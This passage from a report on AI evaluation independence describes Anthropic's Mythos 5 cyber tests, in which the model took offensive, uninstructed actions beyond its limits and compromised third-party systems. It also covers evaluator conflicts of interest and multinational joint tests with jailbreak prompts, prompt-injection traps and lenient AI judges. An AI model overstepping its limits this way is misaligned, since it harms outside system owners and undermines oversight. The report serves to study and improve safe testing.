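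Anthropic has since accepted more of the blame. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because its models had written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

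Both companies seem to share responsibility. Neither checked the connection properly before the tests began, and Anthropic says either could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic also trained the models, and none of the prompts stated which systems were off limits. Still, Anthropic is probably right that a sealed environment would have prevented all four of its incidents, and sealing an environment is much easier than correcting a model's judgement. An agreement between a developer and a tester should name the person who checks the connection before each test.

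### The halt and the October practices

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that both its own and outsiders' tests had resumed by 31 August. Outside testers may have lost up to 39 days with unreleased models. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that some of that training had still not restarted, so the accidents delayed development as well as testing.

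Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

- run tests without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before each evaluation;
- have the model try to break out of the environment beforehand, under close human supervision;
- confirm that the task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for one elsewhere;
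- state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment;
- monitor each run as it happens and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

These rules make tests safer but may make them less informative. According to CyberScoop, Irregular argues that testers must allow some internet access to measure a model's full cyber abilities. AISI had allowed access for that reason but will now require its staff to justify it each time. Real attackers have internet access, so an evaluator who reports a low score should say whether the model had it too.

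OpenAI (2026) promised in August to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access and monitoring. It later said it would give testers recommended security controls for higher-risk tests.

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for any organisation that trains or evaluates AI agents. Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. The limits may be implicit, so most of the cases in the table would probably count even where the prompt set no limits. The definition excludes cases where an agent follows a hostile outsider's hidden instructions, because someone did instruct it.

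The agencies advise testers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. After an incident, investigators should check important facts with people and with models from a different family. METR and Redwood Research had no such second model when they investigated OpenAI's agents. Before restarting, the organisation should confirm that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. It should also notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not its final target. That would include the owners of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's software.

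Green expects courts and others to use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. She advises companies to review the terms on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity in their contracts with developers. An indemnity clause would at least settle in advance whether the developer or the tester pays if a model breaks into a third party's computer.

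## Independence and conflicts of interest

The developers, Irregular and AISI all had reputations to protect when they described those accidents, so readers have reason to ask how independent each account is.

An evaluator is independent if nobody with a stake in the result can change what it finds or what it publishes. Outsiders can rarely check this directly, because a softened finding looks much like an honest, mild one. They can more easily check who could put pressure on the evaluator.

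### Six things to check

| What to check | What a developer can do | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Pay the evaluator's fees, or supply the computing credits a test needs | Raise or cut the institute's budget |
| Who selects the evaluator | Hire one tester and turn another away | Appoint and dismiss the institute's director |
| Who sets the scope | Agree to tests for some risks and decline others | Choose the institute's priorities, as when AISI dropped bias |
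| Who controls publication | Edit or block a report, if the access agreement allows it | Tell the institute to stop publishing |
| Who can end access | Keep back its next model | Ask developers to keep their models back |
| Where staff work next | Offer testers better-paid jobs | Offer senior staff political posts |

An evaluator that is independent of AI developers can still be vulnerable to political pressure. Ministers can abruptly remove the director of a publicly funded institute. A non-profit evaluator is free of that risk but may depend on a developer to renew its agreement. An evaluator that meets most criteria for independence can also be compromised if it fails one badly. For example, an evaluator with its own funding and its own choice of tests cannot make its findings public if it has no right to publish.

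Conflicts of interest arising from staff careers are probably the hardest to police. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts the US centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes him as wanting to recruit talent for "tours of duty". Someone on a two-year tour who hopes to join OpenAI afterwards has a reason not to antagonise it. Yet a developer's former employees may be the best people to test its models. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

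A rule against joining a developer within a year of leaving would reduce the temptation, but it would also put off applicants whom the centre already struggles to attract. A less restrictive rule would take a tester off a developer's models as soon as she starts discussing a job there.

### Would an institute soften its findings?

Critics of voluntary testing often argue that an institute will soften its findings, perhaps without being asked, if it fears losing access to unreleased models. The institute needs the developer's consent to test these models, and the developer loses little by withdrawing it.

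Where the law gives no right of access, the first premise holds for unreleased closed models, so the argument applies mainly to pre-deployment evaluations.

A developer has more to lose by withdrawing access from a government institute than from a private evaluator. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* points out that developers can limit the access of the private evaluators they promote and dispense with their evaluations. A developer that shuts out a government institute loses skilled testers who have found flaws its own staff missed, and politicians may ask what it is hiding. OpenAI seems to value the US centre, since it lobbied the administration in 2026 to preserve the centre's power and publicly called for it to have more resources.

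But turning AISI away may be getting easier for developers, who could now answer critics by pointing to other testers, such as METR and Apollo Research. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also being encouraged to hire their own evaluators.

Fear of losing access could change an honest institute's behaviour too. Suppose it expects to test ten more models from a developer, and thinks a blunt report would raise the chance of losing access to all ten from 5% to 15%. Publishing that report would then mean one fewer future evaluation on average (ten models times the increase of ten percentage points). A conscientious director might decide that one more evaluation is worth softening the wording for. If she decides this way every time, the institute keeps its access for years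 but never publishes a blunt report.

AISI's record with OpenAI is the best evidence that this doesn't always happen. AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 and more in GPT-5.6, and still received GPT-6 Astra before its release. It published its unflattering result on Astra on 28 September 2026, three days after the press had reported that it would not get the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An institute anxious to please the companies would have had good reason to wait. But the US government had asked for those models to be held back, so AISI may have thought it had nothing to gain by pleasing the companies.

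Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable also lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. METR, which helped write the account of OpenAI's runaway agents in August, got a new agreement with OpenAI in November.

These cases are evidence, though weaker than it looks, against the claim that institutes hide serious faults to keep their access. A jailbreak that a developer fixes before launch is only mildly unwelcome, because the company can present it as proof of care. Publicly recommending that a model not be released would test an institute's relationship with a developer much more, and neither AISI nor the US centre appears to have done so.

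An institute could also soften an evaluation in ways that nobody outside would notice, such as by deciding not to run a test. AISI published its post 25 days after Astra's release. It may have waited to avoid spoiling the launch, or it may have needed the time to write up its results.

An institute can make itself less vulnerable to the loss of any one developer by working with many. AISI collaborates with at least four, so losing one would harm its work but not end it. An evaluator with a single large client lacks this protection.

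### The auditors of Gujarat

Some of the best experimental evidence on this kind of pressure comes from pollution auditors. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to file a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random, and for two years those plants followed new rules:

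- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about 900 dollars, from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

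Plants outside the scheme reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A full audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out. At the market price, an auditor who took every reading would usually have lost money, so many auditors probably skipped some readings and invented the numbers.

Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' smoke readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

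Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. In response, the plants cut their average pollution to 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants, measured about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had faced the regulator's harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

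Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules. The same firms reported more honestly when the plant could no longer choose or pay them and someone might check their work, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each part separately. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay itself had an effect, but the researchers had not randomised the timing. They also caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

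The Gujarat audits are most relevant to AI evaluators whom developers choose and pay. These evaluators face a milder version of the same incentive, since a tester with a reputation for leniency might win more work. But there is no evidence that they invent results as Gujarat's auditors did, so there is no reason to expect an 80% improvement from changing who pays them.

The experiment's findings apply less to a public institute, which already gets its money from sources other than the developers it evaluates. An institute depends on developers for access, and the experiment did not vary access. Gujarat's plants had to accept their assigned auditor, and the regulator could cut off the electricity of a plant that broke the rules. A developer with a voluntary agreement could turn down an auditor it disliked.

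Back-checks are also harder with AI. A second engineer can sample the same chimney with the same equipment, but a second AI evaluator may get different results because one evaluator is better at elicitation or because the developer changed a filter in the meantime. For back-checks to work, the developer would have to keep the tested version available for a few weeks so that a second team could repeat a random sample of the tasks with the same tools and token limit. This would catch invented or careless results, but it would miss any leniency the evaluator showed when deciding what to test.

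Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat's experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year. Far fewer organisations can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and if only two can, choosing between them at random gives little protection.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. It had approached several possible funders, and OpenAI provided the money and technical expertise. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI can see all the problems and the solutions to all but 50.

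Epoch could not tell the public about this at first because it needed OpenAI's permission to name the company. It asked before the November announcement but did not receive permission until ahead of the launch of OpenAI's model o3, which set a record on the benchmark. Epoch then named OpenAI as its sponsor but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could read them. It published those details after people began to complain.

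Some of those complaints concerned the mathematicians who had written the problems. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to a post that The Decoder describes. Epoch had less excuse here, because its contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. It admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

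OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems, as Epoch acknowledged in a reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch added that AI laboratories benefit greatly from test sets their models have never seen. This is true of researchers who want to know how good their model is, but less obviously true of a company about to announce a record.

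The 50 problems with hidden solutions were meant to settle such doubts, but comparing scores on them with scores on the other 250 can reveal only a large effect. Suppose a model solves 25% of problems it has never seen. Chance alone could easily make its scores on the two sets differ by up to 13 percentage points, even if it has learned nothing from the other 250 solutions. A model that had gained eight points from training on those solutions could therefore pass the check. Epoch was still finalising the 50-problem set when it published its clarification, after o3 had set its record.

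There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. The arrangement still gave OpenAI an advantage, because it could study the problems to find its models' weaknesses, while Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. The arrangement also made the record harder to believe, which hurt OpenAI if the record was genuine.

Epoch AI remained free to test any company's model on the FrontierMath problems and publish the result. It has since corrected a score to OpenAI's disadvantage, removing an over-budget solution from GPT-6 Astra's result on Epoch's later Erdős benchmark. Epoch now also states on FrontierMath's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

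Early disclosure would have avoided much of the trouble, with almost no downside. Before accepting a developer's money, an evaluator should insist on the right to name the developer from the first day and on a written promise about training. If the developer refuses either, the evaluator learns something useful about its sponsor.

### Meta and Scale AI

In February 2025 the US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, chose Scale AI as the first outside company to evaluate models on its behalf. The two would develop the criteria together, and the tests would cover areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Developers could test a model once and, if they chose, share the results with AI institutes around the world.

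The plan would have let smaller developers get a test that the institute had no time to run. But if developers can see their scores before deciding whether to share them, the institutes will mostly receive favorable ones.

Scale also had a conflict of interest from the start. It was best known for labelling training data for all the major developers, including Google and OpenAI (Axios, *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake*, 2025), so a high score for one of their models would also advertise Scale's data.

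Four months after the institute's announcement, Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta with a small group of colleagues. Scale said it would remain an independent company, but that the deal would "substantially expand" its commercial relationship with Meta (Fortune, 2025).

Meta's stake in Scale creates a conflict of interest even though it carries no votes and so doesn't let Meta vote on how Scale tests models. Scale's managers would know which customer mattered most, and its researchers had just seen their chief executive move to Meta.

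The deal would also have made access harder. Google would have had to show an unreleased model to a company nearly half owned by one of its main rivals. Google might reasonably have refused, even if it trusted every tester at Scale. A conflict of interest can therefore prevent an evaluator from doing its work even if it doesn't bias any results.

The institute could hardly have predicted Meta's investment, but its agreement with the evaluator could have provided for a change in ownership. Such an agreement can require notice before a developer buys a large share of the evaluator, and suspend the evaluator's work until the institute has reviewed the new ownership. The European Commission already has to consider shared ownership when it appoints experts, but a check at appointment would have missed a purchase four months later.

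Scale also had political connections. Fortune reported that Kratsios was a Scale executive for the four years between President Trump's two terms. This isn't evidence that he had any part in the choice of Scale, but it is a good reason for an institute to publish why it chose an evaluator, so that people don't have to guess.

### The White House and the US centre

The pressure on the US centre in 2026 came mainly from its own government. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that in June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the new executive order (carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). They also said the White House had made the centre take down its announcement of the May agreements. The centre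 continued testing models for the government.

The centre has had no permanent director since Chris Fall resigned in July. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) says he left at a delicate moment for federal technology policy. In August, members of Congress began to ask why the public reports had stopped.

In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

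Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding, but outsiders could no longer detect one once the centre stopped publishing.

The administration has a partial defence, because a detailed account of which cyberattacks a model can carry out could help attackers. Security agencies' legitimate concern about this would justify removing technical details from a report, but it is a weak reason for publishing nothing.

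Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argued that the Trump administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The administration's refusal to release key documents about the voluntary testing framework supports his argument. It withheld them despite having reached an agreement in September with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

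Others argue that the new arrangement, by bringing the centre closer to the president, could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence is a serious one, because the centre has often been ignored. It appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models, Mythos or Fable, days before the government took both off the market, but Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on that decision.

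AISI also shows that an institute can have close ties to political leaders and still publish its findings. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. She can bring AISI's findings directly to the prime minister, though her role could put her in an awkward position if one of them embarrassed the prime minister.

The argument about money is weaker, because the centre had a route to more money that did not involve reporting to the White House. The bill to write the centre into law would double its budget to 20 million dollars a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to 100 million. He withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew what the centre would need, but Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said she would have supported it.

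An informal arrangement is also a bad way for the centre to gain prominence, because it leaves no record of who saw a finding or asked for a change. If the White House wants to see the centre's results early, a written reporting line would allow this and let Congress check afterwards what happened to them.

OpenAI's lobbying for the centre suggests that developers don't always threaten an institute's independence. Companies and ministers can each protect an institute from the other. But an institute that owes its survival to a company it tests has another reason to judge that company leniently.

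The centre was close to industry even before it was renamed. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, recalls the November 2023 workshop where NIST began planning the institute. She asked that all its working groups address civil society's concerns, including bias. NIST did not do this, and the proposed group on society and technology became one on safety and security. Oduro works for Data & Society, a research group that studies the social effects of technology, so she is a party to this dispute.

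### Remedies

On 28 September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, proposed a federal clearinghouse for AI audits. The clearinghouse would oversee auditing firms and accredit those that met minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the system, and the clearinghouse would decide which firm audited which developer. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) compares this with the oversight of auditors who check the accounts of public companies. The Associated Press also interviewed Caroline Siegel Singh, one of the paper's two authors, about the US centre.

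The paper overstates how much safety claims about AI rely on developers' own tests and on vendors the developers select when it says they rely on these entirely. AISI, for example, published its findings on Astra the same day. But the paper's proposed remedy closely resembles what worked in Gujarat, since neither the auditor's fee nor its next job would depend on pleasing one client.

The clearinghouse's weak point is that it is voluntary. A developer with something to hide could stay out, or leave after its first bad report, whereas Gujarat's plants could not leave the scheme when they drew a strict auditor. The government could make staying out expensive, for instance by buying only from developers that take part, and a law could require developers to take part.

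The clearinghouse would also be exposed to the government pressure that stopped the US centre from publishing. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have constrained the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so it wants Congress to build up private auditors under government oversight. A president would find it harder to dismiss private auditors, but an administration could still try to pressure the clearinghouse, which would assign auditors and decide who may practise.

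Pooled funding could work without a clearinghouse. If five developers each paid 20 million dollars a year into a common fund, the total would match Obernolte's figure for the centre, and no developer could punish an auditor by withholding its own fee. The developers might still agree to cut the fund together, so their contributions should be fixed for several years. Pooling would help private evaluators most and do little for AISI, which already has public money and fears losing access more than losing fees.

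Accreditation alone would probably not be enough. Gujarat's auditors had to meet technical standards and be recertified every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for false reports. Auditors still falsely passed 29% of readings, because hardly anyone checked their work. Accreditation can keep out incompetent testers, but back-checks are also needed to deal with competent testers who have a reason to be lenient.

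A right to publish, written into the access agreement, helps protect a public institute's independence and costs almost nothing. After giving the developer a short time to fix any problems, the institute should be free to publish what it found and to say whether the developer removed anything important from the report.

That agreement would not bind ministers, so an institute needs a matching rule in law. Congress could require the US centre to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's release, unless the commerce secretary signed an order blocking it and told the relevant committees in writing why it should stay secret.

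## The international network of institutes and its joint tests

An institute's findings are easier to believe when a foreign institute can repeat the test and get the same result, partly because a minister can pressure one institute but not ten at once. Repeating tests could also save work by building trust between governments, which then wouldn't each have to test every model. The main attempt at this kind of cooperation is the Network, through which nine countries and the European Union share methods and run joint tests.

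### Members and mandate

The Network grew out of the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. It first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without signing the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy signed it but belong to the Network only through the European Union.

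China is not a member of the network, although its companies make some of the best open-weight models. India, which hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, is not a member either. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs to it.

The Network's members can agree on methods, publish advice and test models together, but they cannot use the Network to certify a product, overrule one another or make a developer hand over a model. Any member may ignore the Network's advice. These limits probably help to keep the members working together. The European Commission can fine developers, while one of the US centre's duties is to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American companies. The two would struggle to agree on rules, but they can agree on technical methods, such as how to calculate a margin of error.

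### A new name and two explanations for it

The members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and confirmed the removal of "safety" from the Network's name. Britain became the coordinator and agreed to turn the members' discussions into written guidance during 2026, but the role gave it no authority.

The UK government presented the new name as a scientific matter, saying that the Network's priorities had evolved and that measurement methods had to keep pace with AI if the public was to trust and use it.

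The American account is more political. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US centre founded the Network and participates in it to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The trade publication MLex ran the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

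Neither government explained why better measurement required dropping the word. The simplest explanation is that the British and American members had already removed it from their own names. The Network's work since then is some evidence that more than the name has changed. Its two largest joint tests, both from before the renaming, looked mainly at harmful behaviour. Its first guidance document, from July 2026, deals mostly with what models can do and leaves out tests of safeguards. But the members said they chose this scope because new evaluators will probably start with simple automated tests, and later guidance may cover other kinds.

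### Ten languages and a lenient judge

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B in November 2024. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of the published records of the Network's joint tests, found that the pilot's report names only its leaders, so it is unclear what the other members contributed.

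The second exercise was much larger. Singapore and Japan announced a report on it on 11 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety*. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), who took part in the exercise, give the full account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The participants wanted a common way to test safety in different languages and to find out whether an AI model can mark the answers as well as people can.

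The institutes began with 699 English prompts about breaches of privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property theft and jailbreaks. They translated all or some of these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore's institute then put the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the institutes who knew the language checked its judgments.

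Human graders judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model got which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

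The judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Most often, it accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. It also made plain mistakes. One French prompt contained an instruction to keep the password "Delta012" secret, followed by a request for the password. The model replied that it could not reveal the password, but that it was not "Delta012". The judge marked the password as kept secret, even though the reply contained it.

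Figures from Japan's institute show how much such errors matter. Human markers found 81 unacceptable answers among 400 from one model. The judge caught 41 of them and flagged no acceptable ones. A tester who relied on the judge alone would have reported a failure rate of about 10%, instead of the 20% the human markers found. With the other model, the judge caught only 11 of 30 unacceptable answers. The human markers could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which probably made them agree with it more often.

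People also disagreed with one another. In one case, the English and French answers to a question about disabling copyright protection were similar, but the French marker thought the details were enough to act on and the English marker did not. In another, Canada's institute pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test misuse in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so up to a fifth may have come from the markers.

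The exercise was a limited test of whether institutes can reproduce one another's results. Singapore ran the models for all ten languages, in most cases once. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems with the same settings, which was the closest the exercise came to independent repetition. But Japan's section of the report compares its Japanese scores with its English ones and does not quantify the difference between its run and Singapore's.

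An outsider would also have trouble repeating the work, because they can't be sure which Mistral model to download. Vij and colleagues describe both models as having 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma 2, but the Mistral Large that Mistral released openly in 2024 has 123 billion.

### Agents, fraud and broken puzzles

The Network published its third joint testing exercise, on AI agents, on 17 July 2025 during a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Every member except the United States took part. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the exercise from the participants' perspective in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

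Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap. An agent might have to read a file that contained an instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger, or post a list of tweets, one of which included a password. The agents used simulated tools, so no real money or data was at risk.

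Averaged across the languages, the larger, closed model passed about 46% of the tasks, and the smaller, open-weight model about 23%. These figures reflect both safety and competence, because an agent also failed a harmless task if it could not use the tools. That happened in roughly 30% of the harmless English tasks.

Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Canada's institute found that both models carried out fewer hidden instructions in Farsi than in English, but often they had tried to and failed because they could not operate the tools in Farsi. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

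Two AI judges marked the results, and both did worse than the judge in the earlier exercise. Depending on the language, the better one disagreed with human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges classified one task as harmless even though it told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human markers, so an institute can't correct for their errors by lowering every score by the same amount.

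Canada's institute reported a pass rate of 57.1% for the larger model in English, while France's reported 60% for the same results. A model that passed 89 of the 156 tasks would score 57.1%, or 60.1% if eight tasks were excluded as impossible to assess. Seah and colleagues don't explain the difference. Such an exclusion would be enough to produce it, but may not be the actual reason.

AISI led the part on cyberattacks, working with Australia's institute and the EU's AI Office. The three gave two open-weight models 119 hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, with ten attempts at each. Then they changed one setting at a time to see what difference it made.

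The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting did. The better model solved about 68% of the Intercode puzzles and 11% of the Cybench ones. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference. The newer models that AISI tested in 2026 did much better with higher limits, so advice about settings can evidently go out of date within a year.

Some of the puzzles were faulty. One prompt referred to the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In any joint test, institutes that use the same faulty puzzle will get matching but wrong results.

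The write-up's summary of key findings mistakenly swaps two models' results for temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the detailed results, raising the temperature hurt model E's performance and left model F's largely unaffected.

In June 2026 the Singaporean and Korean institutes followed up on the leak work on their own. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) covers 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee. Agents sometimes completed the task correctly but still mishandled data, so a test that checks only for completion would miss this. Adan and colleagues found no further exercise by the Network as a whole.

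### Who runs the models

In each of the three exercises, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. Kenya's role did grow, from marking and analysing answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise to writing ten new fraud tasks and the accompanying tools in the third. But Singapore ran those tasks, and the scoring followed its framework.

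The judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, has no institute in the Network, and Kenya had little control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues do not claim that either fact caused the errors. They also can't tell from the documents whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models but couldn't, or were content to leave it to others. Canada is rich, so lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

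They propose that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. They argue for this on grounds of fairness and independence, but there is also a scientific reason. When one institute runs the model and nine mark the answers, the institutes can learn whether they agree about marking, but not whether they would have got the same answers from the model.

The United States influenced the third exercise without taking part in it, because the participants used the US centre's version of Cybench.

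### Two institutes, two scores

Suppose two institutes test the same model on 200 questions each, and one reports a score of 70% and the other 62%. They would want to know whether the gap comes from their methods or from chance.

If each institute drew its own questions at random from a large pool, the two results are independent. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of a gap that luck alone would produce, is then the square root of (0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200) + (0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200), or about 4.7 percentage points. The gap of eight points is 1.7 standard errors, less than the 1.96 required by the usual 95% standard. The true gap could be anything from about −1 to 17 points, so the institutes can't tell from these results whether their methods differ.

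Now suppose both institutes used the same 200 questions. Some questions are hard for any model, and this no longer adds noise to the comparison, because both institutes faced them. Only the questions on which the institutes got different results matter. There might be 24 of these:

| | Second institute: pass | Second institute: fail |
|---|---|---|
| First institute: pass | 120 | 20 |
| First institute: fail | 4 | 56 |

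The scores are still 70% (140 of 200) and 62% (124 of 200). But if the methods were equivalent, the 24 disagreements should split about evenly, and a split of 20 to 4 would be very unlikely. Dividing the difference between 20 and 4 by the square root of their sum gives 16 ÷ √24, or about 3.3 standard errors, so the gap is almost certainly real.

A paired test does not always find a significant difference. If the institutes had disagreed on 84 questions, split 50 to 34, the scores would not change, but the gap would again be only about 1.7 standard errors. With these scores, the paired difference is significant only if the institutes disagree on about 66 questions or fewer.

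A model's inconsistency can easily produce that many disagreements. On about half of the Intercode puzzles in the third exercise, a given model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. Two institutes using identical methods would often get different results on such puzzles if each ran the model only once. Repeated attempts reduce this noise, although in that exercise the benefit levelled off after about five.

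Pairing also lets the institutes read the 24 answers in question. They can mark each other's transcripts too. If the second institute's markers also score the first institute's answers at 70%, the two agree about marking, and the gap must come from how they ran the model. If they score those answers at 62%, the marking explains the gap.

### What the members agreed in 2026

The Network published a list of eight points of agreement on 13 February 2026, based on the San Diego meeting. As set out in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should:

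- decide what an evaluation is for before running it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose settings that suit the aim, whether that is the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use;
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately, with the elicitation it involved;
- make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists;
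- estimate uncertainty, and make tests resemble real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to any of these points. The fifth has the most practical effect because it rules out giving a single score to a mixture of tests. France's institute had complained about this in the third exercise, where one pass rate combined refusing criminal requests with completing legitimate tasks.

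The members did not agree on the more contentious questions: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how what it measures could lead to harm, what to prioritize when money is short, how much to publish about dangerous abilities, how flexible a standard report should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it.

The Network's first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. It builds on a draft by NIST and advises outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic marking. It does not cover designing new tests, interpreting results or testing agents, though the members think much of the advice also applies to agent tests.

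All of it is advice, so no tester is under an obligation to follow it. One who does will record or report:

- what the test should measure, and why the chosen benchmark measures it;
- the exact model version, the company hosting it and the settings;
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them;
- each change to the prompts or settings, with the reason and the effect;
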